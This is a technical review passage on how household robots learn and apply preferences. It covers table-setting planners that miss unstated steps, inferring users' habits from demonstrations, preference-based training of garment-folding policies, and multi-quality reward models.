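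SetItUp is therefore good evidence that a language model can apply written customs to new situations, such as a table for four with two left-handed diners, but weaker evidence that it can supply the customs unaided. A model newer than GPT-4 might need less help.

The description makes several assumptions that a household might reject:

- **Culture:** A Western diner gets a napkin to the left of the plate, with the fork on top of it, and a glass to the right of the spoon. Ramen chopsticks go to the right of the bowl, although many people in Japan lay them crosswise in front of it.
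- **Handedness:** Diners are right-handed unless the instruction indicates otherwise, and a left-handed diner gets a mirrored setting. Some left-handed people are used to the standard setting and may not want this.
- **Seating:** The table has two usable sides with three places each. Two diners can face each other or sit side by side, but they cannot share a corner.

These rules amount to a single standard of the kind discussed in the previous section. But they are much easier to change than a trained policy, because an owner could edit the English description and have the language model rewrite the program.

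### A plan for two people

Even when every object is in the right place, the plan behind it can lack steps that people care about. Suppose an owner says "set the table for two", and the planner produces this list:

1. Place a plate at each seat.
2. Place a fork to the left of each plate.
3. Place a knife to the right of each plate.
4. Place a cup above each knife.

The robot carries out all four steps. The owner then turns both knives so that their blades face the plates, turns the cup handles to the right, and asks why the plates made so much noise. To satisfy this owner, the plan needed three more lines:

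- Turn each knife so that its blade faces the plate.
- Turn each cup so that its handle points to the right.
- Lower each plate gently, and let go only once it rests on the table.

A plan can leave out such steps because the instruction omits them, the planner's list of actions doesn't include them, the success criterion doesn't require them, or the training examples rarely show them.

People giving instructions leave out what they expect the listener to know, and general models ought to fill this gap. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *NormAct*, using 550 simulated scenes they built so that a planner could reach its goal by either following or breaking an unstated social norm. Tasks included washing used dishes and turning off taps. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of cases but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose when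 the prompt named a broad category of norm, and further when it stated the rule.

Giving Gemini 3 Pro a description of the relevant objects in the scene helped more than giving it general norms from a large collection, so lack of knowledge was apparently not the main problem. Similarly, a planner may be able to explain which way a knife blade should face but still not check how the knife in front of it is lying.

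**The planner has no action for the step.** Many planners must choose actions from a fixed list. One benchmark, described in the next part, offers 17, including "pick", "place", "pour" and "wash". "Place" takes an object and a location, with no way to specify which side of the knife should face the plate or how softly to put the plate down. SetItUp has a similar limit, since it treats a knife as a rectangle and none of its relations refers to the blade.

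A planner that writes free sentences avoids this restriction. A picture of the finished table could show the blade and the handle directly, though even an accurate one would not show how gently the plate was set down. Image models also still make mistakes with such pictures. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two of Google's image models draw the intended result of steps in everyday physical tasks, and found at least one problem in 67 of 86 images.

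**The success criterion leaves out the unstated step.** *RxBrain* (2026) reports 100 trials of each method on a task in which a robot takes a plate, a fork and a knife from a rack and arranges them into a valid place setting. A knife with its blade facing outward could pass or fail, depending on what the judges count as valid.

Planners can do very well on steps that a criterion specifies. *SEES* (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma 4 a prompt with explicit rules for dividing chores into steps. The model's plans matched the benchmark's in 63 of 64 cases. This is strong evidence that the model can produce the expected steps, but it does not test whether the model can supply steps missing from the benchmark's own plans.

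**The examples rarely show the step.** If only 3 of 100 demonstrators turn the cup handle, a policy that imitates them faithfully will turn it about 3% of the time. A policy can also learn a brief step poorly even when everyone performs it. If laying a place takes 60 seconds and lowering the plate carefully takes one, that second is less than 2% of the recorded movements, so a policy can get it wrong and still closely match the demonstrations on average. Written examples have a similar gap, because few people bother to write that they put a plate down gently.

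Fixing one cause may only expose another. An owner can tell the robot to lower the plates gently, but this won't help if the planner can issue only "place plate on table". Even if the planner can pass on the word "gently", the policy may never have learned how to lower a plate that way. And if the robot practises with a reward for speed, it may unlearn the gentle movement.

### Inferring a preference and planning with it

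When an owner's habits differ from custom, the planner has to infer them from what the owner has done before. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether planners fail at this inference or at the planning that follows. They first posted the study in February 2025, and its latest version includes models from 2026.

Of the 290 preferences in their benchmark, 75 are about details of an action, such as filling a cup halfway, 135 are about choices such as where to put things, and 80 are about the order of tasks. In each test, the model receives three demonstrations by a simulated user, then a vague instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations are unlabeled and reflect several habits, so the model has to work out which habit matters for the new task.

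The team compared three conditions. In the first, the model infers the preference and plans in a single response. In the second, it writes the preference down and then plans with it. In the third, the researchers supply the correct preference and the model only plans. They scored each plan by edit distance, the number of actions to insert, delete or replace to match a reference plan. The reference plans averaged about 16 actions for choices and 36 for order.

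| Model and type of preference | Both at once | Infer, then plan | Correct preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, choices | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choices | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, order | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |

GPT-5.5 received exact text records of the demonstrations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4-pro also received text and scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

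Doing both at once gave the worst results throughout. Xu, Yang and colleagues conclude that inferring the preference is the main weakness. They are clearly right about choices, since the errors almost vanish once the model has the correct preference. The evidence on order is more mixed. Supplying the correct preference removes only 2.7 more edits than having GPT-5.5 first write down the preference it infers, and 9.8 remain. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because a plan can respect the user's order and still differ from the single reference plan.

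One of the study's examples resembles the missing steps in table setting. After demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often skipped the washing when it had to infer the preference and plan at the same time. It was much more likely to include the washing after writing the preference down. Even prompting it to consider the user's preference, without writing it out, cut its ordering error from 24.5 to 15.7.

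The team also withheld the demonstrations to test how much a model could infer from general knowledge. Without them, GPT-5.5 picked the right preference 82% of the time for choices but only 19% for order. With them, it scored 92% and 78%. A model can often infer from custom where food belongs, but not whether a particular person tidies before or after cooking. A better model would not close the gap on order without more information about the person. The older GPT-5.2 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on order without demonstrations, at 18%.

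These figures may overstate how well the models would do in a real home, because the models chose from a list of all the possible preferences. The main experiments also left out the 75 preferences about details of an action. Those are the most similar to preferences about blades, handles and gentle placing, so the study provides little evidence of how well current models would infer them.

### When a preference meets a physical limit

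A plan can follow a person's preference and still be impossible for the robot to carry out. For example, someone may want everything on a table laid flat when the table is too small. Li and colleagues combined preferences with physical constraints in a system for tidying and other chores.

In their system, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts the objects into groups and decides how to place them relative to each other, such as on top or side by side. A separate optimisation program then calculates exact positions, keeping the objects close together, parallel and stable. If objects would collide or topple, the language model receives a written description of the problem and revises the plan. The owner can also object in words or rearrange things, and the model summarises the change as a preference for next time.

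Dividing the work this way made sense with the models of the time. An earlier version of LLM-GROP had the language model propose the positions. In a test with only three to five pieces of tableware, that version placed everything on the table without collisions in 57% of cases, while the optimisation program did so in every case.

Li and colleagues also tested whether examples in the prompt helped the model apply a preference to new scenes. Examples raised the score from 67 to 85 out of 100 with plain boxes and cylinders, but only from 89 to 93 with everyday items. Familiar objects may have given the model more information, but the two tests used different preferences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

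In simulated chores, plans based only on physical constraints did not reflect what the person wanted, and plans based only on preferences were sometimes impractical. The combined system handled both, and a real robot arm used it to tidy a table. However, the researchers chose each preference so that at least one physically possible arrangement would satisfy it. The tests therefore left out harder cases, such as a table that is too small, where the robot would have to give up part of the preference or ask the owner what matters most.

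### What newer models change

Newer models sometimes include steps that older ones missed. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) includes a task in which the robot has to pour something into a bowl that is upside down. Gemma 3 poured without first turning the bowl over, but its successor, Gemma 4, included that step, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 are therefore poor evidence of what today's planners cannot do.

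A planner that serves guests in the usual order may be following the household's rule or repeating what it learned from the web. The most recent test, *LUDIUS* (2026), separates these explanations by reversing the rules in 11 episodes so that they go against custom, and changing the scoring to match. It covered seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. Some runs succeeded under both versions of a rule, including rules about whom to serve first and how to hand over an object. These successes show that a model can follow a household's stated rule even when it goes against custom, but 11 episodes are too few to establish how reliably models do this.

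## Learning one person's way from examples

A planner can follow a household's rule once someone has stated it, but many owners could not state theirs. A third view is that the robot should learn each person's preferences from examples, such as demonstrations of a fold, corrections to a movement, or the contents of a tidy drawer.

### The case for learning from the owner

The person who wears the shirts decides how they should be folded. If Ben folds his in halves, he is not making a mistake, even if most people prefer thirds. An example from the owner is direct evidence of what they want, which standards and customs can only help guess.

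Examples also show details that instructions leave out. "Fold it in thirds" does not specify which side goes first, where the sleeves lie or how tight the bundle should be. One demonstration shows all of this, and it may include steps the owner would never think to mention, such as smoothing the cloth before the second fold. It also includes accidental details. Ana may have started with the left sleeve only because she was standing on that side. Several examples help separate her preferences from accidents, since details that stay the same across ten shirts probably matter more than those that vary.

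### Corrections, other people's shelves and written rules

Early methods required very little of the owner. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) argued in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* that people find it hard to steer a many-jointed arm through an ideal movement, so their method let people make slight improvements to the movements the robot proposed. On grocery checkout tasks, a person could click on a better movement in a ranked list or push the arm to shift one point of its path, for example to keep a knife away from a flower.

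The robot scores each movement $y$ in a situation $x$ as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(x, y)$, such as its distance from fragile objects. When the person replaces $y$ with a better movement $\bar{y}$, the weights change by the difference in features:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, \bar{y}) - \phi(x, y)$$

If the correction moves the knife from 5 cm to 20 cm from the flower and changes nothing else, only the weight on that distance rises. Jain and colleagues showed that the robot can learn even from imperfect corrections. As long as each one closes, on average, some fixed fraction of the gap to the best movement, the robot's average shortfall shrinks at the same rate as if the person had shown it perfect movements. The guarantee assumes that a weighted sum of the chosen features can express the person's taste. This is plausible for knives and glasses, but the features that matter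 for a crumpled shirt are much harder to list in advance.

Corrections from one person reveal little about objects that person has not yet dealt with. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, filled such gaps with other people's choices, much as online shops recommend products. They surveyed more than 1,200 people about sorting toys into boxes and groceries onto shelves. Their system gives each pair of objects a rating from 0 (keep apart) to 1 (keep together), and predicts the missing ratings:

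$$\hat{r}_{ij} = \mu + b_i + b_j + s_i \cdot t_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_i$ reflects how often people in general keep pair $i$ together, and $b_j$ reflects how readily user $j$ groups things. The last term captures personal taste. Suppose the average is 0.5, the pair pasta and tomato sauce adds 0.1, the user's general habit subtracts 0.05, and their taste for grouping by meal adds 0.35. The prediction is 0.9, so the two should share a shelf. The system then divides the objects among the available shelves. This method would help little with someone whose taste resembles nobody else's.

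In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) replaced the survey with a language model. The owner types a few examples of where things go, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarises them as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new items such as navy socks. The owner can read the rule and see at once if it is wrong. The same method can learn how to put each item away, such as placing shirts but tossing socks. With two examples per storage place, the system chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects in 96 written scenarios, and a real robot correctly put away 85.0% of objects.

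### Objects with more than one acceptable place

People only loosely follow their own rules about where things go. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) describes PARSEC, a benchmark for which 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in a pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. In a comparison of fridge arrangements, real people varied more from one set to the next than invented personas with fixed sorting rules did. In one illustration, a person keeps peanut butter on different shelves at different times. A summary based on one arrangement would treat one of those shelves as the only right one.

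Their system, ContextSortLM, can record several valid places for an object. The language model GPT-4 first writes rules for each arrangement it has seen. In a second request, it merges these rules into one structured record in a JSON-like format. The model then receives this record and the current contents of the shelves, and completes a list of placement commands. If the record allows peanut butter on two shelves and the bread is already on one of them, the model can use the bread's location to choose between them.

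ContextSortLM matched the person's own placement for 59% of objects. A similar system that described the preferences in ordinary prose reached 53%, and a variant of TidyBot that saw only one earlier arrangement reached 44%. These figures count any other shelf as an error, even one the person would have accepted, so the researchers also recruited 108 online raters. Each rater looked at a person's earlier arrangements and the results from four systems, then marked which results matched that person's preferences perfectly.

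| System | One column of identical shelves | Grid of identical shelves | Different kinds of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| Prose description of earlier arrangements | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Current shelf contents only | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of the four | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because raters could accept several results, and on average they accepted about 1.3 of the four. Few differences between systems were statistically significant when raters ranked the results. Ramachandruni and Chernova take this as a sign that people tolerate reasonable variation. Raters did object when a system put an unrelated item in a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

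ContextSortLM's clearest advantage was in furniture with different kinds of surface, where the prose version tended to crowd similar objects together. The percentages for this furniture are consistent with only 28 ratings, but 17 against 2 is still a large gap. A more basic limitation is that the raters were strangers inferring someone else's taste, and some said the person's preferences were unclear. The record can also preserve accidents. If someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the fridge may become a valid place for mugs.

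### Moving a policy from one fold to another

A written record works for preferences about where things go, but a fold is a series of movements, so the policy itself has to change. In February 2026, Moletta and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm compared ways of changing the policy on two real robot arms. They used three garment types, labelled trousers, sleeves and T-shirt, with three folds for each. A person recorded the demonstrations by steering the arms with a virtual-reality app.

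To teach the robot fold 1, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a reference policy on 100 demonstrations of fold 3.
2. They recorded 60 demonstrations of fold 1, the preferred fold. For 20 of these, a person let a partly trained policy run and took over when necessary, which supplied examples of getting out of trouble.
3. They took 60 demonstrations of fold 2 as examples of what to avoid.
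4. They started a new policy as a copy of the reference policy, then trained it towards fold 1 and away from fold 2.

The folds' roles were then swapped so that each was preferred once. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary diffusion policy on only the preferred demonstrations, starting from a model that had learned a separate folding task.

### What DPO, RPO, KTO and RKO compare

All four training methods rely on the same measurement. During training, a computer adds random noise to a recorded movement and the policy has to predict that noise. The squared error of the prediction, $e_\theta$, is low when the policy is likely to produce that movement in that situation. If $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's error on the same example, the new policy's gain is

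$$G = e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta$$

A positive gain means that the new policy has moved closer to the recorded movement than the reference policy was.

**DPO**, or direct preference optimization, compares one preferred example with one dispreferred example. It puts their gains into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of scores, so it needs no separate reward model. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $w$ for the preferred example and $\ell$ for the dispreferred one, training maximises

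$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(G^w - G^\ell)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Only the difference matters, which is a weakness. Suppose both errors start at 0.50. If the error on the preferred fold rises to 0.55 and the error on the other fold rises to 0.80, the gains are −0.05 and −0.30. The difference is +0.25, so the objective improves even though the policy has become worse at the fold the owner wants. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generators.

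**Relative preference optimization (RPO)** compares each preferred example with every dispreferred example in the current batch of training data. *Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to image generators and gave more weight to pairs with similar prompts and images. The KTH team instead compared camera images from the demonstrations.

**KTO** takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It needs no pairs, because it compares the new policy with the reference policy on each example separately:

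$$\sigma\big(q\,(\beta G - Q)\big)$$

The label $q$ is +1 for a preferred example and −1 for a dispreferred one, and $Q$ is a baseline close to the average gain in the batch, but never below zero. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) developed this version in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* for images that people had simply liked or disliked. The curve is flat at both ends, so examples with very large or very small gains have little influence. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the method more robust to noisy and contradictory labels.

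**RKO** is the KTH team's own combination. It judges examples one at a time, as KTO does, and borrows RPO's similarity weights. For preferred example $i$ and dispreferred example $j$, the weight is

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(-(1-c_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(-(1-c_{ik})/\tau\big)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ measures how alike their images are, up to a maximum of 1, and $\tau$ is 0.15. A preferred example counts $1 + \max_j \omega_{ij}$ times, and a dispreferred one counts $\sum_i \omega_{ij}$ times, before rescaling to an average of 1.

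Suppose a preferred example has similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 to three dispreferred ones. The weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the preferred example counts 1.71 times. An example equally similar to all three would count 1.33 times. This weighting is meant to concentrate training on moments when the cloth looks much the same but the two folds require different movements, such as the first grasp on a flat shirt.

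The formula does this only roughly. The weights for each preferred example always add up to one, so they reflect which dispreferred example is closest but not how close it is. If all three similarities were 0.45 lower, the preferred example would still count 1.71 times. The weighting still seems to help, since RKO generally scored lower without it.

### A reversed sign in the published formulas

Moletta and colleagues printed the gain in their KTO and RKO formulas with the wrong sign, as $e_\theta - e_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta$. As printed, the formulas reward the policy for larger errors on preferred examples. Suppose the reference error is 0.50 and the new policy's error is 0.40. With $\beta = 12$ and a baseline of zero, the correct formula gives $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$, while the printed one gives $\sigma(-1.2) = 0.23$. The printed formula would give 0.77 if the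 new policy's error were 0.60.

The original work supports the correction. Li and colleagues reward a policy for making a preferred example more likely than the reference policy does. Gu and colleagues show that an example becomes less likely as the squared error grows. *DRAGON* (2025), a study of music generation, writes KTO with the reference error first. The KTH formulas for DPO and RPO also lack minus signs, but their two omissions cancel, so training still moves the policy in the right direction.

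The reversed sign is probably a misprint. A policy that had learned to avoid the preferred fold should have scored very badly, and RKO did not. Anyone programming the method from the paper would need to reverse the printed sign.

### How well the robots learned the folds

The KTH team scored each run step by step, because a pass-or-fail score would hide partial progress. Each correct pick or place earns points, and a complete fold scores 1. A pick counts only if the robot lifts the cloth, and it is worth slightly more than a place. A run ends when the robot finishes, hits the table, locks its joints or gets into a state it cannot recover from. The robot loses no points for recovering from a mistake.

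An average of 0.6 could therefore mean that six runs in ten were perfect and the rest failed immediately, or that every run stopped a little past halfway. The score also doesn't measure neatness, so a wrinkled shirt gets full marks if the robot picked and placed the cloth in the right spots.

The table gives the average over ten runs for each method and fold.

| Garment and fold | Ordinary training | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
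|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Trousers 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Trousers 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Sleeves 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sleeves 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sleeves 3 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| T-shirt 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
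| T-shirt 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

RKO had the highest score in four of the nine tasks, KTO in three and RPO in two. Of the four preference methods, only RKO beat ordinary training in every task, although the team writes that three did so consistently. KTO beat it in eight tasks, RPO in seven and DPO in five.

No single task is convincing evidence that RKO beats ordinary training, because scores varied widely from run to run. On trousers fold 1, the standard deviation was 0.17 for RKO and 0.38 for ordinary training, and the 0.21 difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.13. On T-shirt fold 1, the difference is 0.11 and the standard error 0.14. RKO's lead in all nine tasks is better evidence, since that would happen only about once in 512 tries if RKO were no better than ordinary training. Its lead over KTO is much less certain, because it scored higher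 on six tasks and lower on three.

The reason RKO did better is less clear. The preference methods had 60 extra demonstrations of another fold, and they started from a different model than ordinary training did. The preferred demonstrations may also have differed between methods. The team states that every method used the same ones, but also that the 20 takeover recordings came from running each policy separately.

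### What an owner could realistically supply

The study shows that a robot can shift from one fold to another with a moderate amount of data. However, the researchers chose the folds and no user judged the results, so the study did not test whether the robot can satisfy an owner. A later section covers the separate problem of whether people's demonstrations match their preferences.

The amount of data is also a problem. The demonstrations last 24 to 29 seconds on average, so 60 of them take about 25 minutes to record. If spreading out the garment takes another minute each time, teaching one fold of one garment takes nearly an hour and a half. The owner would also have to learn to steer two arms and supervise the takeovers. A couple who fold their T-shirts differently would have to do this twice, since each policy in the study learned a single fold.

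Giving 20 demonstrations would be more bearable. The team tested 20 to 95 demonstrations on trousers fold 1 and sleeves fold 1, and RKO generally did better than ordinary training. But with 20 demonstrations on the trousers, it did worse than every other method. The team suspects that so few examples confused it. Counting a score of at least 0.75 as a success, the team estimated an 87% probability that RKO beats ordinary training on the trousers and 70% on the sleeves, so the evidence for the sleeves is weak.

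An owner does not have to record the dispreferred examples, because a company could reuse recordings of other folds. But the owner may not dislike a fold just because it differs from their own. If Ana would accept ten of the sixteen T-shirt bundles, training against one of those ten discourages a result she would have been happy with, perhaps one that is easier for the robot to make.

As with the collar setting, the company could do the training, and the owner would only have to identify a fold. Sixty demonstrations of each of 16 folds make 960 recordings, which would take under seven hours at 25 seconds each, plus the time to reset the shirt. The owner could then put one folded shirt in front of the camera, and the robot would load the matching policy. DegustaBot, the table-setting system, similarly works from a person's past arrangements. The robot can't tell from a folded shirt how gently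 the owner handled it, but small corrections like those Jain and colleagues collected could teach it some of that later.

### Laundry robots on sale in 2026

In February 2026, Weave Robotics began shipping Isaac 0, a stationary home robot that folds laundry and costs about $8,000. Jungco (2026), in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, reports that the robot folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes, that the company updates its model every week, and that remote staff correct mistakes. According to company figures in New Atlas, the robots have folded customers' clothes for more than 2,000 hours and handle over 1,000 pounds of laundry a week.

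Weave has also opened pre-orders for Isaac 1, which has wheels and can tidy as well as fold. Fox News reports a price of $7,999, or $449 a month. According to Morgan's *Forget the LG CLOiD*, owners can start it on demand or on a schedule and choose from five colours. It is unclear whether owners of either robot can choose how it folds a shirt.

Isaac 0's remote staff could in principle help with this. They correct folds much as the KTH researchers did when they took over from a failing policy, and the owner doesn't have to record anything. If the staff followed each household's preferred fold, their corrections could serve as demonstrations of that fold, as long as Weave kept them separate by household.

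## Scoring several qualities separately and choosing among them at the time of use

A fourth view is that developers should score qualities such as speed, neatness and care separately, train one policy on all the scores, and let users choose the trade-off each time they use the robot. An owner's preferences can change with the occasion. Someone who folds shirts carefully for a suitcase may want gym shorts folded as fast as possible, and a policy trained only on that person's careful folds gives them no way to choose speed instead.

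### Two pairs of folded shorts

Suppose Ana and Ben watch two videos of a robot folding the same shorts. In rollout A, the robot finishes in 40 seconds but leaves wrinkles and uneven edges. In rollout B, it takes 90 seconds but leaves the shorts smooth with their edges lined up.

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | A | B |
| Which is faster? | A | A |
| Which has fewer wrinkles? | B | B |
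| Which is better aligned? | B | B |

Ana and Ben gave the same separate labels for speed, wrinkles and alignment. They disagree only about whether smoother shorts are worth another 50 seconds. If they had each given only an overall vote, the votes would have split, and a reward model trained on them would score the two rollouts equally and learn nothing from them about any of the three qualities.

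Ana's own overall choice might change to B if she were packing for a trip, but her answers to the other three questions would stay the same. Separate labels are also safer to pool. If people vote on which rollout is better, a majority that prefers fast folding can outvote Ben, but pooling their answers about which one was faster doesn't override anyone's preference.

Torne and colleagues had the same problem when their robot moved toast from a tray to a plate. In one rollout it might pick up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. People found it hard to decide which was better overall, and their answers were noisy.

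### One reward model for many qualities

A Stanford University team released a method called Freeform Preference Learning in June 2026. An annotator watches two complete rollouts side by side and compares them on several qualities, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The annotator can name these qualities in plain words and can mark the rollouts as equal on any of them.

A single reward model learns from all the comparisons. It is a vision-language model that receives images from a rollout and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Because the name of the dimension is ordinary text, the developers don't need a separate model for each one, and what the model learns about "speed" can carry over to "fast" or "efficient". Training minimises

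$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\Big((2y_k - 1)\big(r_\phi(\tau_i \mid l_k) - r_\phi(\tau_j \mid l_k)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the two rollouts, $l_k$ is the name of dimension $k$, and $K$ is the number of dimensions on which the annotator compared this pair. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives the score $r_\phi(\tau_i \mid l_k)$. The label $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first rollout on that dimension and 0 otherwise, so the factor $2y_k - 1$ is +1 or −1 and makes the difference in scores equal the preferred rollout's score minus the other's. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the labelled pairs. This is the usual penalty for pairwise comparisons, summed over the dimensions.

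Suppose a partly trained model scores the two pairs of shorts like this:

| Dimension | Score for A | Score for B | Annotator's choice | Probability the model gave that choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 | 0.3 | A | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Alignment | 0.2 | 1.0 | B | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Freedom from wrinkles | 0.5 | 0.1 | B | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The total penalty is about 1.55, and more than half of it comes from wrinkles, where the model has the order wrong. The next training step will therefore change the wrinkle scores the most. The team drops comparisons that the annotator marked as equal, so they do not count toward the total.

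The model assigns a score at each moment of a rollout, based on the images so far, and the rollout's total score is the sum. Torne and colleagues plotted the moment-by-moment scores for one table-setting rollout. The scores for the plates, the cup and the cutlery each changed around the time the robot placed those items. A model trained on overall preferences instead produced a large spike near the end, when the robot was not completing anything important.

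### A policy that takes scores as input

The second stage trains the policy. The reward model first scores every recorded rollout on a fixed list of dimensions, and the policy then learns to imitate each rollout with those scores in its input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r_\phi(\tau \mid l_1), \ldots, l_{K_\pi}, r_\phi(\tau \mid l_{K_\pi})\big)\right]$$

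In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, $T$ is the number of steps in rollout $\tau$, $s_t$ is what the robot sensed at step $t$, and $a_t is the movement it made. $K_\pi$ is the number of dimensions in the policy's list. Without the names and scores, the formula would describe ordinary imitation.

The policy is trained on both rollouts of folding shorts, along with their scores. Rollout A has a high speed score and a low alignment score, and rollout B has the reverse. The robot's user then enters the scores they want, and the policy produces the kind of movement that had similar scores in the recordings.

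The raw scores have no natural scale, so the team subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation. If speed scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a rollout's speed score of 7 becomes 1.5. The policy receives these numbers as text after the instruction. One sample prompt for folding shorts lists ten of them, including 2.2 for the quality of the first fold, −0.5 for the third fold and 1.2 for speed.

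RECAP, the Physical Intelligence method, also adds text about quality to the policy's input, but it labels short stretches of movement as positive or negative. Freeform Preference Learning scores each whole rollout on several qualities. This preserves more detail about what was good but less about when it was good, since a fumble in the middle of a fast rollout gets the same speed score as the rest of it.

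After training, the robot tries the task again, people compare the new rollouts, and the developers retrain both models.

### Results on four real tasks

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, running 20 rollouts per method on each task. The robot had to set a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery; plate toast; fold shorts in three successive folds; and put a cube into one of three bowls.

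| Training | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the original demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful rollouts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, more labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

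The average of 75% is 38 percentage points above the next best method. Part of this gap comes from the cube task, which tests whether a user can direct the policy to a chosen bowl. The other methods could not do this, so they scored near the one-in-three rate expected by chance. Without the cube task, the gap is still 33 points.

The result for shorts is the least certain of the four. The robot succeeded 11 times out of 20, compared with 6 for the best alternative, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. The leads on the table and toast tasks are much less likely to be.

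Freeform Preference Learning gets several labels from each pair of videos, but the row with more labels rules out the possibility that it won just by having more data. For the table and the toast, the team collected about as many overall labels as separate ones. Doing the same for shorts would have cost too much, but the annotators still spent more time on overall labels than on separate ones. The extra overall labels barely changed the average.

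Policies trained only on success learned to put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down carefully. Separate scores for carefulness and smoothness provided a training signal for improving both qualities.

The published real-robot results do not include a method like RECAP, which the team compared only in simulation. RECAP-style training is a stronger baseline than imitating successful rollouts, so the advantage over the best current way of using success labels may be smaller than 38 points.

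### A narrow win and a new combination in simulation

Scoring qualities separately showed little benefit in one simulated task, where the robot had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in the right order and without dropping either. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of attempts (standard error 9 points), compared with 79% (standard error 6 points) for overall preferences with the same number of labels. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't establish that separate labels helped. The benefit may be small because the task has a clear correct result. An attempt with the right order and no drops is better on every dimension, so people have little to trade off.

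Another simulation tested whether the policy could combine qualities in a way that was absent from the recordings. In the recordings, the robot placed a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy succeeded every time and took 253 steps on average, while the other methods took 334 to 406. With different target scores, the same policy placed the nut on the left peg just as reliably.

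For the shorts, the equivalent would be a fold as fast as A and as smooth as B. The simulation makes this more plausible, but it is an easy case because a robot can move quickly to either peg. Smoothing cloth takes time regardless of the target score.

### The words annotators choose

The annotators named their own dimensions for the toast. They used 41 distinct labels across 295 pairs of rollouts, which is evidence that a single question about quality combines many separate concerns. But several labels meant the same thing. The team sorted them into six topics, and the most frequent were plating quality, hygiene and speed. The sample prompt for the toast policy has only five dimensions.

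The team set the dimensions in advance for the table and the cube. For the shorts, the paper describes them as predefined in one place and as written by annotators in another. The toast is therefore the only real task that clearly tested letting annotators name the dimensions themselves, and much of the evidence is about the value of separate labels, regardless of who names them.

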